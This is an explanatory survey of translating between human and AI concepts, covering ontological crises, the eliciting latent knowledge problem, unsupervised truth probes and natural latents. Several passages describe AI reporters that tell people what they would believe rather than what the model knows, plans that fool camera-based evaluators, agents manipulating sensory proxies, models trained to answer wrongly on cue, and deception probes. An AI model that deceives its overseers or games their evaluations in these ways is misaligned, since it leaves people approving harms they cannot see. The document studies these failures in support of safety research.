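# Translating Between the Internal Concepts of Minds and Models

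## What does it mean to translate between two systems' internal concepts, and who needs it?

Translating between internal concepts means finding a map from the terms one system uses to describe the world to the terms another uses. Either system may be a person, a brain or an artificial neural network. For example, a person who looks at a photograph of a dog applies the concept "dog", while an image network that processes it computes a list of unlabeled numbers at each layer, perhaps 768 of them at one layer. A rule that turns one of these lists into "dog" for photographs of dogs and "no dog" for all others translates a small part of the network's description into the person's.

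### Basic vocabulary

A system's frame is the set of internal concepts or variables with which it describes its inputs. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, usually call this an "ontology". A translation takes a state in one frame to the state with the same meaning in the other. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model produces to represent a whole input, such as a text or an image. A latent variable is a quantity that a model does not observe but posits to explain what it does observe. If a person sees fur and a wagging tail behind a fence and infers a dog, the dog is latent.

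Researchers commonly train a probe to find the rule for "dog". A probe is a small model, often a single linear map, that predicts a concept from a network's activations without changing the network. Fine-tuning does change the network, by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Both methods usually rely on paired data, which are examples where researchers know the states of both systems on the same input. Here, each example is a photograph with the network's activation and a person's verdict. A round-trip test translates a state into the other frame and back, then checks whether the result matches the original. Many papers call this cycle consistency. A model organism, a term from biology, is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden fact, goal or habit so they can score their methods against it.

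Six mathematical terms recur.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Linear map | A rule that makes each output number a fixed weighted sum of the input numbers |
| Rotation | A linear map that turns a space about its origin and preserves all lengths and angles (papers often count mirror reflections too) |
| Cosine similarity | The cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions |
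| Entropy | The average uncertainty about a variable, −Σ p log₂ p; a fair coin has one bit |
| Conditional entropy | The average uncertainty about one variable that remains after one learns another; zero if the second settles the first |
| KL divergence | D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), the penalty for using the distribution Q in place of the true distribution P; zero only if they agree |

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) define "means the same" for the case where a person judges the behaviour of an AI system. They represent the person's frame as a function λ that takes a trajectory ξ, which is a complete record of states and actions, and returns a list of strengths, one for each feature the person cares about. A second frame λ′ returns its own list for the same trajectory. A linear map M translates the second frame into the person's if M(λ′(ξ))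 = λ(ξ) for every possible trajectory.

Lang and Forré add a further condition because people often judge from partial evidence. In one robotics experiment, evaluators watching video of a simulated hand sometimes believed it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. The evaluator's believed feature list for that trajectory includes a grasp that the true list lacks. A belief-compatible translation must also map the believed features in one frame to the believed features in the other, for every observation. With such a map, a substitute model of the evaluator can represent any goal and any pattern of feedback that the true model could.

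### Existence, uniqueness and checking

The definition requires agreement on every trajectory, but paired data cover only some. This gap raises three questions that discussions of translation often conflate: whether a translation exists, whether it is the only one, and whether anyone could tell that it is right.

Whether a translation exists depends on what each system retains. A network trained only to separate indoor from outdoor scenes may discard whatever distinguishes a dog from a cat. The conditional entropy of "dog" given the activation is then above zero, and no map can recover the concept in every case. Zero conditional entropy guarantees that some map exists, but this guarantee is weak. A layer that merely copied the pixels would often meet the condition, and the probe would then have to recognise the dog itself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report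 on how to get a model to disclose what it represents about the world, describes the hardest cases as those in which a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals. In those cases, a trained reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers are looking for. Researchers studying natural latents, which are latent variables that make parts of the data independent and can be recovered from each part alone, are looking for conditions under which a better-behaved translation must exist.

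More than one translation may fit all the paired data. Suppose every dog in the training photographs wears a collar and nothing else does. A probe for "dog" and a probe for "collar" then give the same results on every photograph. Adding photographs of a collared cat or a dog without a collar would distinguish the two. Other competing translations may fit equally well however much evidence is collected, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued for translation between human languages.

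Checking a translation is a separate difficulty, even when only one translation is correct. People can supply the answers to questions about dogs, but not when a thief has swapped a diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera, which is the kind of case that concerns Christiano and colleagues. A direct translator answers from what the model itself represents, while a human simulator answers as a person looking at the same evidence would. The two agree on the questions that people can answer correctly, so those questions can't show which one we have. Researchers know the right answers for model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a known property, but a method that finds a planted fact might still miss one that arose in ordinary training.

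### Who needs a translation

The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, describes its core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, face much the same task when they name a network's internal parts. Christiano and colleagues consider the two efforts closely related because both require deciding which of many interpretations of a model is correct. Other groups want maps between two networks, or between a network and a brain.

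| Aim | Translate from | Translate into | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting of a model's knowledge | The model's activations | Answers to people's questions | People approve a plan whose harm the model had predicted |
| Naming a model's concepts | Parts or directions of its activations | Human words | An auditor clears a model because of a wrong label |
| Comparing two models | Activations of one model | Activations of the other | A warning signal that works in one model fails silently in the other |
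| Relating brains to models | Recordings of brain activity | A model's activations, or the reverse | Scientists mistake the flexibility of a fit for a fact about the brain |
| Carrying a goal into a new world model | States of the new model | States of the old model, which the goal refers to | The system pursues something its designers never intended |

A neuroscientist with a poor map will usually find out soon, because it will predict new recordings poorly. But a person who relies on a model's reports may notice nothing wrong, because the most important errors concern events they cannot observe.

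### Ontological crises

Carrying a goal into a new world model is the oldest of these problems in the alignment literature. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose designers defined its goal in terms of one model of the world and which later adopts a better model. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. After the agent switches to quantum physics, its model may contain no atoms, leaving the goal with nothing to refer to. The designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the environment, and a sensory signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

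His proposal keeps the goal unchanged and translates the new model's states into the old model's. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U a utility function that assigns a number to each state of O₀. If φ maps each state s of O₁ to a state of O₀, then U(φ(s)) is the score of s. If φ is probabilistic, the score is the average of U over the old states that s could map to, weighted by probability.

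To choose φ, de Blanc restricts himself to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensory reading in each state. The actions and the readings are the same in both models. He then looks for φ, together with a map ψ in the opposite direction, such that either model can simulate the other. Starting from a new state, one should be able to translate it into the old model, apply the action there, translate back, and arrive at nearly the prediction that the new model gives directly. Computer scientists call this relation bisimulation. The mismatch to minimise is

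Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ),

plus the same terms with the two models exchanged, where D adds up the KL divergences of the matrices' columns.

He tried the criterion on a corridor. The agent first believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. A simple search from random starting points found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched each new end to the same old end, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matched the new middle square to the two old interior squares with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as it should. A graded goal would also translate sensibly, with old scores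 of 0, 1, 2 and 3 along the corridor becoming 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

de Blanc also ran what amounts to a round-trip test. Old states that go through the new model and back return to themselves with probabilities of 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. In the other direction the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, which is unsurprising, since five squares cannot pass through four without loss.

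The corridor is an easy case because the agent can tell its ends apart. de Blanc requires that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states, but in a symmetric environment structure alone doesn't determine a unique φ. For example, suppose an environment has four identical rooms in a ring, with the actions "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" and the same sensory reading everywhere. Shifting every room by one place leaves all the matrices unchanged. If φ is an optimal map, φ followed by such a shift is equally good, so a goal of standing in room 3 may become a goal of standing in any of the four. When the new model is also a ring of four, all of these maps pass the round-trip test perfectly. Knowing which room the agent occupies now under each model would break the tie, but the criterion excludes such paired data.

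Symmetry does not cause this problem when the goal assigns the same reward to states that look alike. Lang and Forré study a two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a fixed button, which allows sixteen arrangements. An evaluator sees the grid only from below and rewards pressing the button. The researchers know in advance that only the pressing action can earn a reward, but not in which arrangements. If they allow a separate reward for each arrangement, the evaluator's feedback does not determine the goal. The same feedback does determine it if they assume that the evaluator doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or reflected, because only three unknown rewards then remain (for the hand on the button, beside it or diagonal to it).

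Christiano and colleagues raise another objection to the bisimulation criterion. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors so that the true state X looks to a person like a different state Y. Mapping X to Y reproduces the person's expectations exactly, so the criterion ranks it above the correct answer, which is to map X to "a situation where the sensors look like Y". A goal of keeping a diamond safe would then be met even if the diamond had been stolen. They add that this would probably not surprise de Blanc, who offered his method as an ad hoc first attempt and noted that it was computationally intractable for large models.

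Doing without a translation can be worse. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an agent built to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Its designers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or they may know but be unable to identify what represents diamond in the agent's learned model. Suppose they avoid both problems by letting the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms. When the agent encounters evidence for quantum physics, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer.

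Even a good translation may leave questions that physics doesn't settle. Once the agent's model contains neutrons, something has to determine whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts towards the goal. Arbital compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which share some but not all of the parts of a human mind. The article also predicts problems well before the agent discovers any new physics, as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent what it already models.

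In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) generalised the difficulty from agents that change their minds to any two world models. He notes that people value latent variables, such as the actual happiness of strangers they will never meet, and asks which functions of which variables in the environment or in another model, if any, correspond to them. Some may have no counterpart. For example, a person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but an AI system's accurate model of the world would contain nothing for that wish to refer to.

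## Can a model be trained to report what it knows rather than what people would believe?

Even when a human concept has a good counterpart inside a model, that counterpart can be hard to access because people can only reward answers that look right to them. Christiano and colleagues study this problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators.

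### The vault and the reporter

A network called the predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake will then score as well as one that stops the thief.

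The predictor could hardly forecast such a video without representing the swap in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a reporter, a second output stage that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Trainers can't label plans they don't understand, but they could train the reporter on scenarios where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly about the complicated plans.

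Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows. They rely on cases that few people would dispute, in which the question is about something concrete and some feature of the predictor's computation both tracks the answer and improves its predictions. They hold solutions to a demanding standard, in which one researcher proposes a training method and another tries to describe a possible world, however unlikely, where it produces a dishonest reporter. Such a counterexample shows that the method is not guaranteed to work, but it is weak evidence about how often the method would fail in practice.

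### Why two reporters get the same score

Suppose the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

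| Scenario | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly carries it off | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | None, because people can't tell |

The two reporters give different answers only in the third scenario, which the training set leaves out. They therefore have identical loss, the measure of error that training minimises. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes where the direct translator gives the correct answer.

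Which one training produces then depends on which is easier to find. Christiano had earlier described this problem using two mismatched world models. The person's model consists of possible states s, a prior probability P for each, and a function O that gives the observation each state would produce. The AI's model has its own states s′, prior P′ and function O′. Given an observation ω, the intended method computes P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω), uses a map c to translate the result into the person's states, and answers from those. The unwanted method computes P(s | O(s) = ω), which is what an ideally rational person would infer from ω.

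The two methods share some parts, but the intended one also has to specify c, while the unwanted one has to specify P and O. Christiano thought P and O might well be simpler than c, because people arrive at their world models partly by looking for simple ones that predict what they ordinarily see. No similar pressure keeps c simple. He wasn't confident in this argument and allowed that c might turn out to be simple.

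The unwanted method in effect translates indirectly, using the AI's model to generate a video and the person's model to interpret it. Like the flawed map in the objection to de Blanc's criterion, it reports "there is a cat" when a perfectly hacked camera shows a cat. Christiano noticed that a tiny change in the AI's state near the perfect hack can switch this translation from "cat" to "hacked camera", because a person would see that something was wrong if the picture flickered slightly. Penalising such jumps might favour the intended translation, but it is difficult to define which of the AI's states are close to each other without relying on the indirect translation.

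Even the intended map loses information. If the AI's model contains bacteria and the person's does not, the person will learn from the translated report only that Alice is sick. Christiano came to think this loss was tolerable, reasoning that events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences they can understand.

### Better labels and three penalties

An obvious remedy is to train on cases where the trainers know the answer but an ordinary observer would get it wrong. For example, a trusted person could tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of, and this person exploits one that the observers overlook. A reporter that simulates the observers will make mistakes in training, but one that simulates someone who checks all hundred weaknesses will not. The second reporter fails only when an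 attack depends on something that no person understands, and the trainers have no labels for those attacks.

AI assistants could extend this limit by teaching people more. However, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than any process that also explains it to people. Christiano and colleagues therefore turn from the data to penalties on the reporter itself.

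Penalising complex reporters ought to favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only has to define some concepts in the predictor's terms. But a larger predictor may need a larger translator, while the model of people stays the same size. Suppose the simulator always takes a billion parameters. The penalty would favour a translator that takes ten million for a small predictor, but not one that takes two billion for a predictor working at the level of atoms or fields. Asking only about diamonds doesn't remove the problem, since even one concept may need a long definition.

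A penalty on computing time could give the translator an advantage, because the simulator has to reason through the human model for every question, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. This advantage might even grow with the size of the predictor. The counterexample is a training set whose problems are fairly easy for the human model. The simulator's computing time then stays constant, while a translator may have to examine many of the predictor's variables, of which there could be 10¹³. Adding very hard problems, such as breaking a cipher, doesn't necessarily help because both reporters may fail on them. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive than the others and leave open whether some clever dataset would overcome it.

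**Consistency.** The simulator treats each input separately, so comparing its answers across inputs could expose it. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that describes tampering only in the visible case looks suspicious. If training penalizes such inconsistencies, a bad reporter can give whatever answers pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it could always find some. Otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, whereas people normally need further assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. The difficulty of finding a story that passes depends mainly on the human model, so it need not increase as the predictor grows. They describe this argument as far from watertight. A separate objection from logic is that a reporter could make its answers true by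 reinterpreting the words in them.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a different penalty, which favors reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers vary widely but are unrelated to what the predictor represents. At the time of the original report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution to the worst case exists.

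### Where would the missing information come from?

One response to the ELK report considers what would follow if someone succeeded. It defines an automated ontology identifier as a method that takes a predictor and a finite set of correct answers to easy cases, and returns a reporter guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no" and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. It assumes, in the method's favor, that the predictor already computes something close to what such a reporter needs.

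Such a method can be applied repeatedly. Every new "yes" is certain to be right, so one can add it to the easy set, train another predictor on different sensor data, and run the method again. If a suitable predictor always exists, there is no reason for the process to stop before it has answered every case correctly. The critics inferred that a safe method generalises either not at all or very far, though they didn't prove that the process would reach every case.

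They find the second possibility hard to believe, because how a concept extends to strange cases depends on what people want it for. Suppose surgery turns a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog looks healthy but can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. To extend both "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, a reporter must be sensitive to what people value about dogs and diamonds, but the training set contains only answers to plain factual questions. They argue that refusing to answer in strange cases doesn't avoid the problem, because recognising which cases are too strange requires the same information.

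One reply from commenters was that a concept needn't apply everywhere. A reporter could output "ambiguous" when the diamond has been taken apart and reassembled, and a planner could be limited to plans that get a clear "yes". Another was that the argument first sets aside cases where the question has no clear meaning, then later depends on them. If those cases are included from the start, the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists becomes implausible, so it's unsurprising that it has an implausible consequence. A third reply was that ELK is about the many cases where the truth is clear-cut but people can't see it.

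The replies look strong for the diamond. If a thief has replaced it with a fake, it is clearly gone, and a reporter can say so without a theory of human values. The dog is harder, because a person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think "Is the dog healthy?" was a clear-cut question too. The repeated procedure also works only if every round is safe. If each round had an independent 1% chance of admitting a wrong "yes", the chance of completing a hundred rounds without one would be only 37%.

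### Searching for truth by its consistency

Experimenters have tried to avoid human labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that behaves as truth should under negation. They turn each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" activation they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they treat the "No" activations likewise, which removes most of the trivial difference between the two endings. They then train a linear probe p, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimise the average of

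[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

where x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the lazy solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero. So do 0 and 1, which means that the loss can't tell truth from falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading made it more accurate.

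Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, common-sense questions and news topics. Across five of the models, leaving out one that had been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe that used the correct labels reached 83.7%. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This did not mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

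This result separates what a model represents from what it outputs, but it doesn't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, because people can answer all of these questions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss can be zero for any property that divides the questions into two groups, not only for truth. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. The theorem does not show whether a linear probe can express a given h or whether training would find it.

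Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that this can happen. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

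A subtler test avoids that explanation. The example answers in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting points, yet almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information was present, but the CCS search had found something else. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist beyond CCS, because features that track what various groups believe help a model predict internet text, and beliefs obey the same rules of consistency as knowledge.

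Later work tried to fix the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the failure to an implicit assumption that, once the effect of the "Yes" and "No" endings is removed, the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the search with a calculation that returns a set of directions, each scored for its consistency under negation. A researcher can then see when several features are consistent, but still has to decide which one represents truth.

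### Models that answer wrongly on cue

To test labelled probes, researchers need cases where they know a model has the right answer but it outputs a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provides such cases, with 12 datasets and 96 models fine-tuned to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes usually tracked the right answer regardless of the model's output, especially in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes followed the output.

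The study scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than its training questions.

This is the most encouraging of the early results for ELK, since the probes generalised from easy questions to harder ones. However, fine-tuning a model to make errors when given a cue may leave its original computation intact and add a switch near the end, which would make the truth unusually easy to find. The same doubt applies to later models with planted secrets, such as those in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025).

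### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that probes can be very accurate on data like their training data, but this accuracy reveals little about what they detect. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On similar statements containing "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. A probe that detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would behave this way. Probes from the middle layers performed well on both kinds of statement.

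Probes for deception perform similarly well on a familiar kind of test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces an earlier probe on Llama 3.3 70B that reached an AUROC of 0.963 on role-played deception. With a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive ones. The study then turns to Chinese models, whose censorship is a case of withheld knowledge that researchers did not plant.

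Unsupervised methods have moved beyond CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The method did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, which is unsurprising, since nothing in the task description pointed to that preference. The same study gives an example of people being consistent but often wrong. On a task where models are far better than humans, five annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

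Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran the broadest stress test, comparing unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard methods, which train on labelled examples of an easier task and so resemble the original ELK proposal. Each item in one dataset was a maths problem with a right and a wrong solution. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent to the model, and that a character's agreement is more prominent than punctuation or tense.

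When the prompt asked whether public political statements were factually correct, every method except one family of combined probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

The team also tested methods on sequences of computer commands, where malicious examples are rare in practice. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, an example of easy-to-hard generalisation, but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter model. In another test that mixed maths with statements of political values, the methods were about as confident about the values as about the maths.

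Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and they concede that some of their datasets are artificial. Their results still matter for the vault, because anyone using these methods on questions nobody can answer would have no test set to reveal such a failure.

Two recent proposals train the model to do the reporting itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model that has access to the model's internal states, whereas activation oracles use a separate decoder. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under many levels of oversight, tells it which level applies, and then asks it to behave as if the evaluator were ideal. In the report's example of the hundred software weaknesses, a model trained this way could take the ideal evaluator to be a person who checks all hundred. Its answers would then fit every level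 of oversight used in training but still miss an attack that no person understands.

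## When is a translation guaranteed to exist?

A reporter can succeed only if the model contains what it is meant to report. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that the model must contain it under certain conditions. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the same observations but may explain them with different latent variables. They identify which of Alice's latents must be a function of Bob's, whatever latents Bob uses.

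### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose both agents divide what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as photographs of the front and back halves of a bicycle. A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once one knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

A mediator accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other. A latent Λ′ is redundant if either part alone settles its value, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

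Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a plain red bicycle is redundant because either photograph shows it. It isn't a mediator, because even if you know the colour, you can still use the front wheel to estimate the size of the back wheel. A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator. A standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can estimate it nearly equally well from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one chunk tells you almost nothing more about those in a distant chunk.

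Wentworth and Lorell's central result is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. If Λ′ could be either "red" or "blue" at a single value of Λ, then at that value some possible values of X₁ would give "red" and some possible values of X₂ would give "blue". Because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, these values would sometimes occur together, and f₁ and f₂ would disagree. Redundancy requires them to agree, so Λ′ can have only one value for each value of Λ.

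Therefore, if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Mediation is a reasonable requirement for a latent that is supposed to explain how the two parts are related.

The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she wants it to be a function of any mediator Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself, since each trivially mediates, so each must determine Alice's latent on its own. This is the redundancy condition, so natural latents are the only mediators with this guarantee. The proof has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because a constant is a function of anything Bob could choose but is useless as a concept.

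The guarantee covers only translation from Bob's latent to Alice's, unless Bob's is also natural, in which case each determines the other. This direction is the useful one for the SmartVault, because if a human concept is natural, someone could in principle compute it from a model's latents, even if most of what the model represents has no human counterpart. But the proof doesn't provide the function or show that it is linear. Theorems on linear identifiability do show linearity for certain kinds of model.

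### Three worked cases

Let A, B and C be independent fair coin tosses, with X₁ = (C, A) and X₂ = (C, B). C is a natural latent because it can be read from either X₁ or X₂, and the two are independent once C is known. If Bob's latent is the whole of X₁, he can translate it into Alice's C by dropping A, but Alice can't recover A from C. Bob might instead store A and a bit that records whether A and C differ. Together these two bits determine C, but neither gives any information about C alone, and no linear probe on them could get C right every time. If Bob used a strong cipher instead, the translation function would be impractical to find, but the theorem would still guarantee that it exists.

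Now let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that agree 90% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree only if both functions are constant. A constant doesn't mediate between correlated bits, so there is no exact natural latent. If Alice uses X₁ as her latent and Bob uses X₂, both latents mediate perfectly, but Bob's leaves

H(X₁ | X₂) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

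of Alice's one bit undetermined.

Fortunately the theorem tolerates small errors. The mediation error ε_med is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one that the mediation formula implies. With two parts, it equals their mutual information given Λ, which is the number of bits that each part still reveals about the other. The redundancy error ε_red is the larger of H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂). Wentworth and Lorell prove that

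H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

They illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails had the majority, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The batches nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the range. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, out of about one bit. Because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits.

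But the majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Even if we know that both batches have a majority of heads, finding 900 heads in one is still evidence that the other has about 900 and not 600.

### How close to natural can a latent be?

Pairs of variables typically have no exact natural latent, and the bits that agree 90% of the time are an example. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects the problem to two measures of common information from the 1970s. Gács and Körner's measure is the entropy of the largest variable that each part determines with certainty. Wyner's is the smallest amount of information about the parts that a perfect mediator can carry. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal. For the 90% bits, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 and Wyner's is 0.873, while the mutual information between the bits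 is 0.531.

A small amount of noise can make the two measures differ greatly. If X₂ is a perfect copy of a fair bit X₁, both measures are 1 bit. If a fresh coin toss replaces the copy 1% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure falls to 0, although X₁ and X₂ still have 0.955 bits of mutual information.

A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how small the two kinds of error can be together. It uses a looser measure of redundancy error, I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), which is the information that X₁ still adds about the latent once one knows X₂. For any latent and any pair of variables,

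I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The last term is the mediation error. If it is zero, the two redundancy errors must add up to at least the difference between Wyner's measure and the mutual information. For the 90% bits, this minimum is 0.342 bits, or about 0.17 bits for each part if the two errors are equal.

For two variables with a joint normal distribution, the best perfect mediator has a redundancy error that rises towards half a bit for each variable as their correlation approaches 1. It drops to zero only when the variables are identical. Leaving some of the correlation unexplained reduces the redundancy error, and at the best balance the mediation and redundancy errors each approach about 0.2 bits. These errors may be small compared with the variables' mutual information, which is about 2.8 bits at a correlation of 0.99 and grows without limit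 as the correlation approaches 1.

The same half bit appears in one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, where they expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. For a coin of unknown bias, a batch of 1,000 flips gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and a second batch adds another half bit. This addition doesn't shrink with larger batches, because doubling the data always halves the variance of the estimate. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, so the addition would be about 2.5 bits. The bias rounded to the nearest tenth is a better candidate for a shared concept than the exact bias, although estimates from two batches can still round differently when the true value is close to a rounding boundary.

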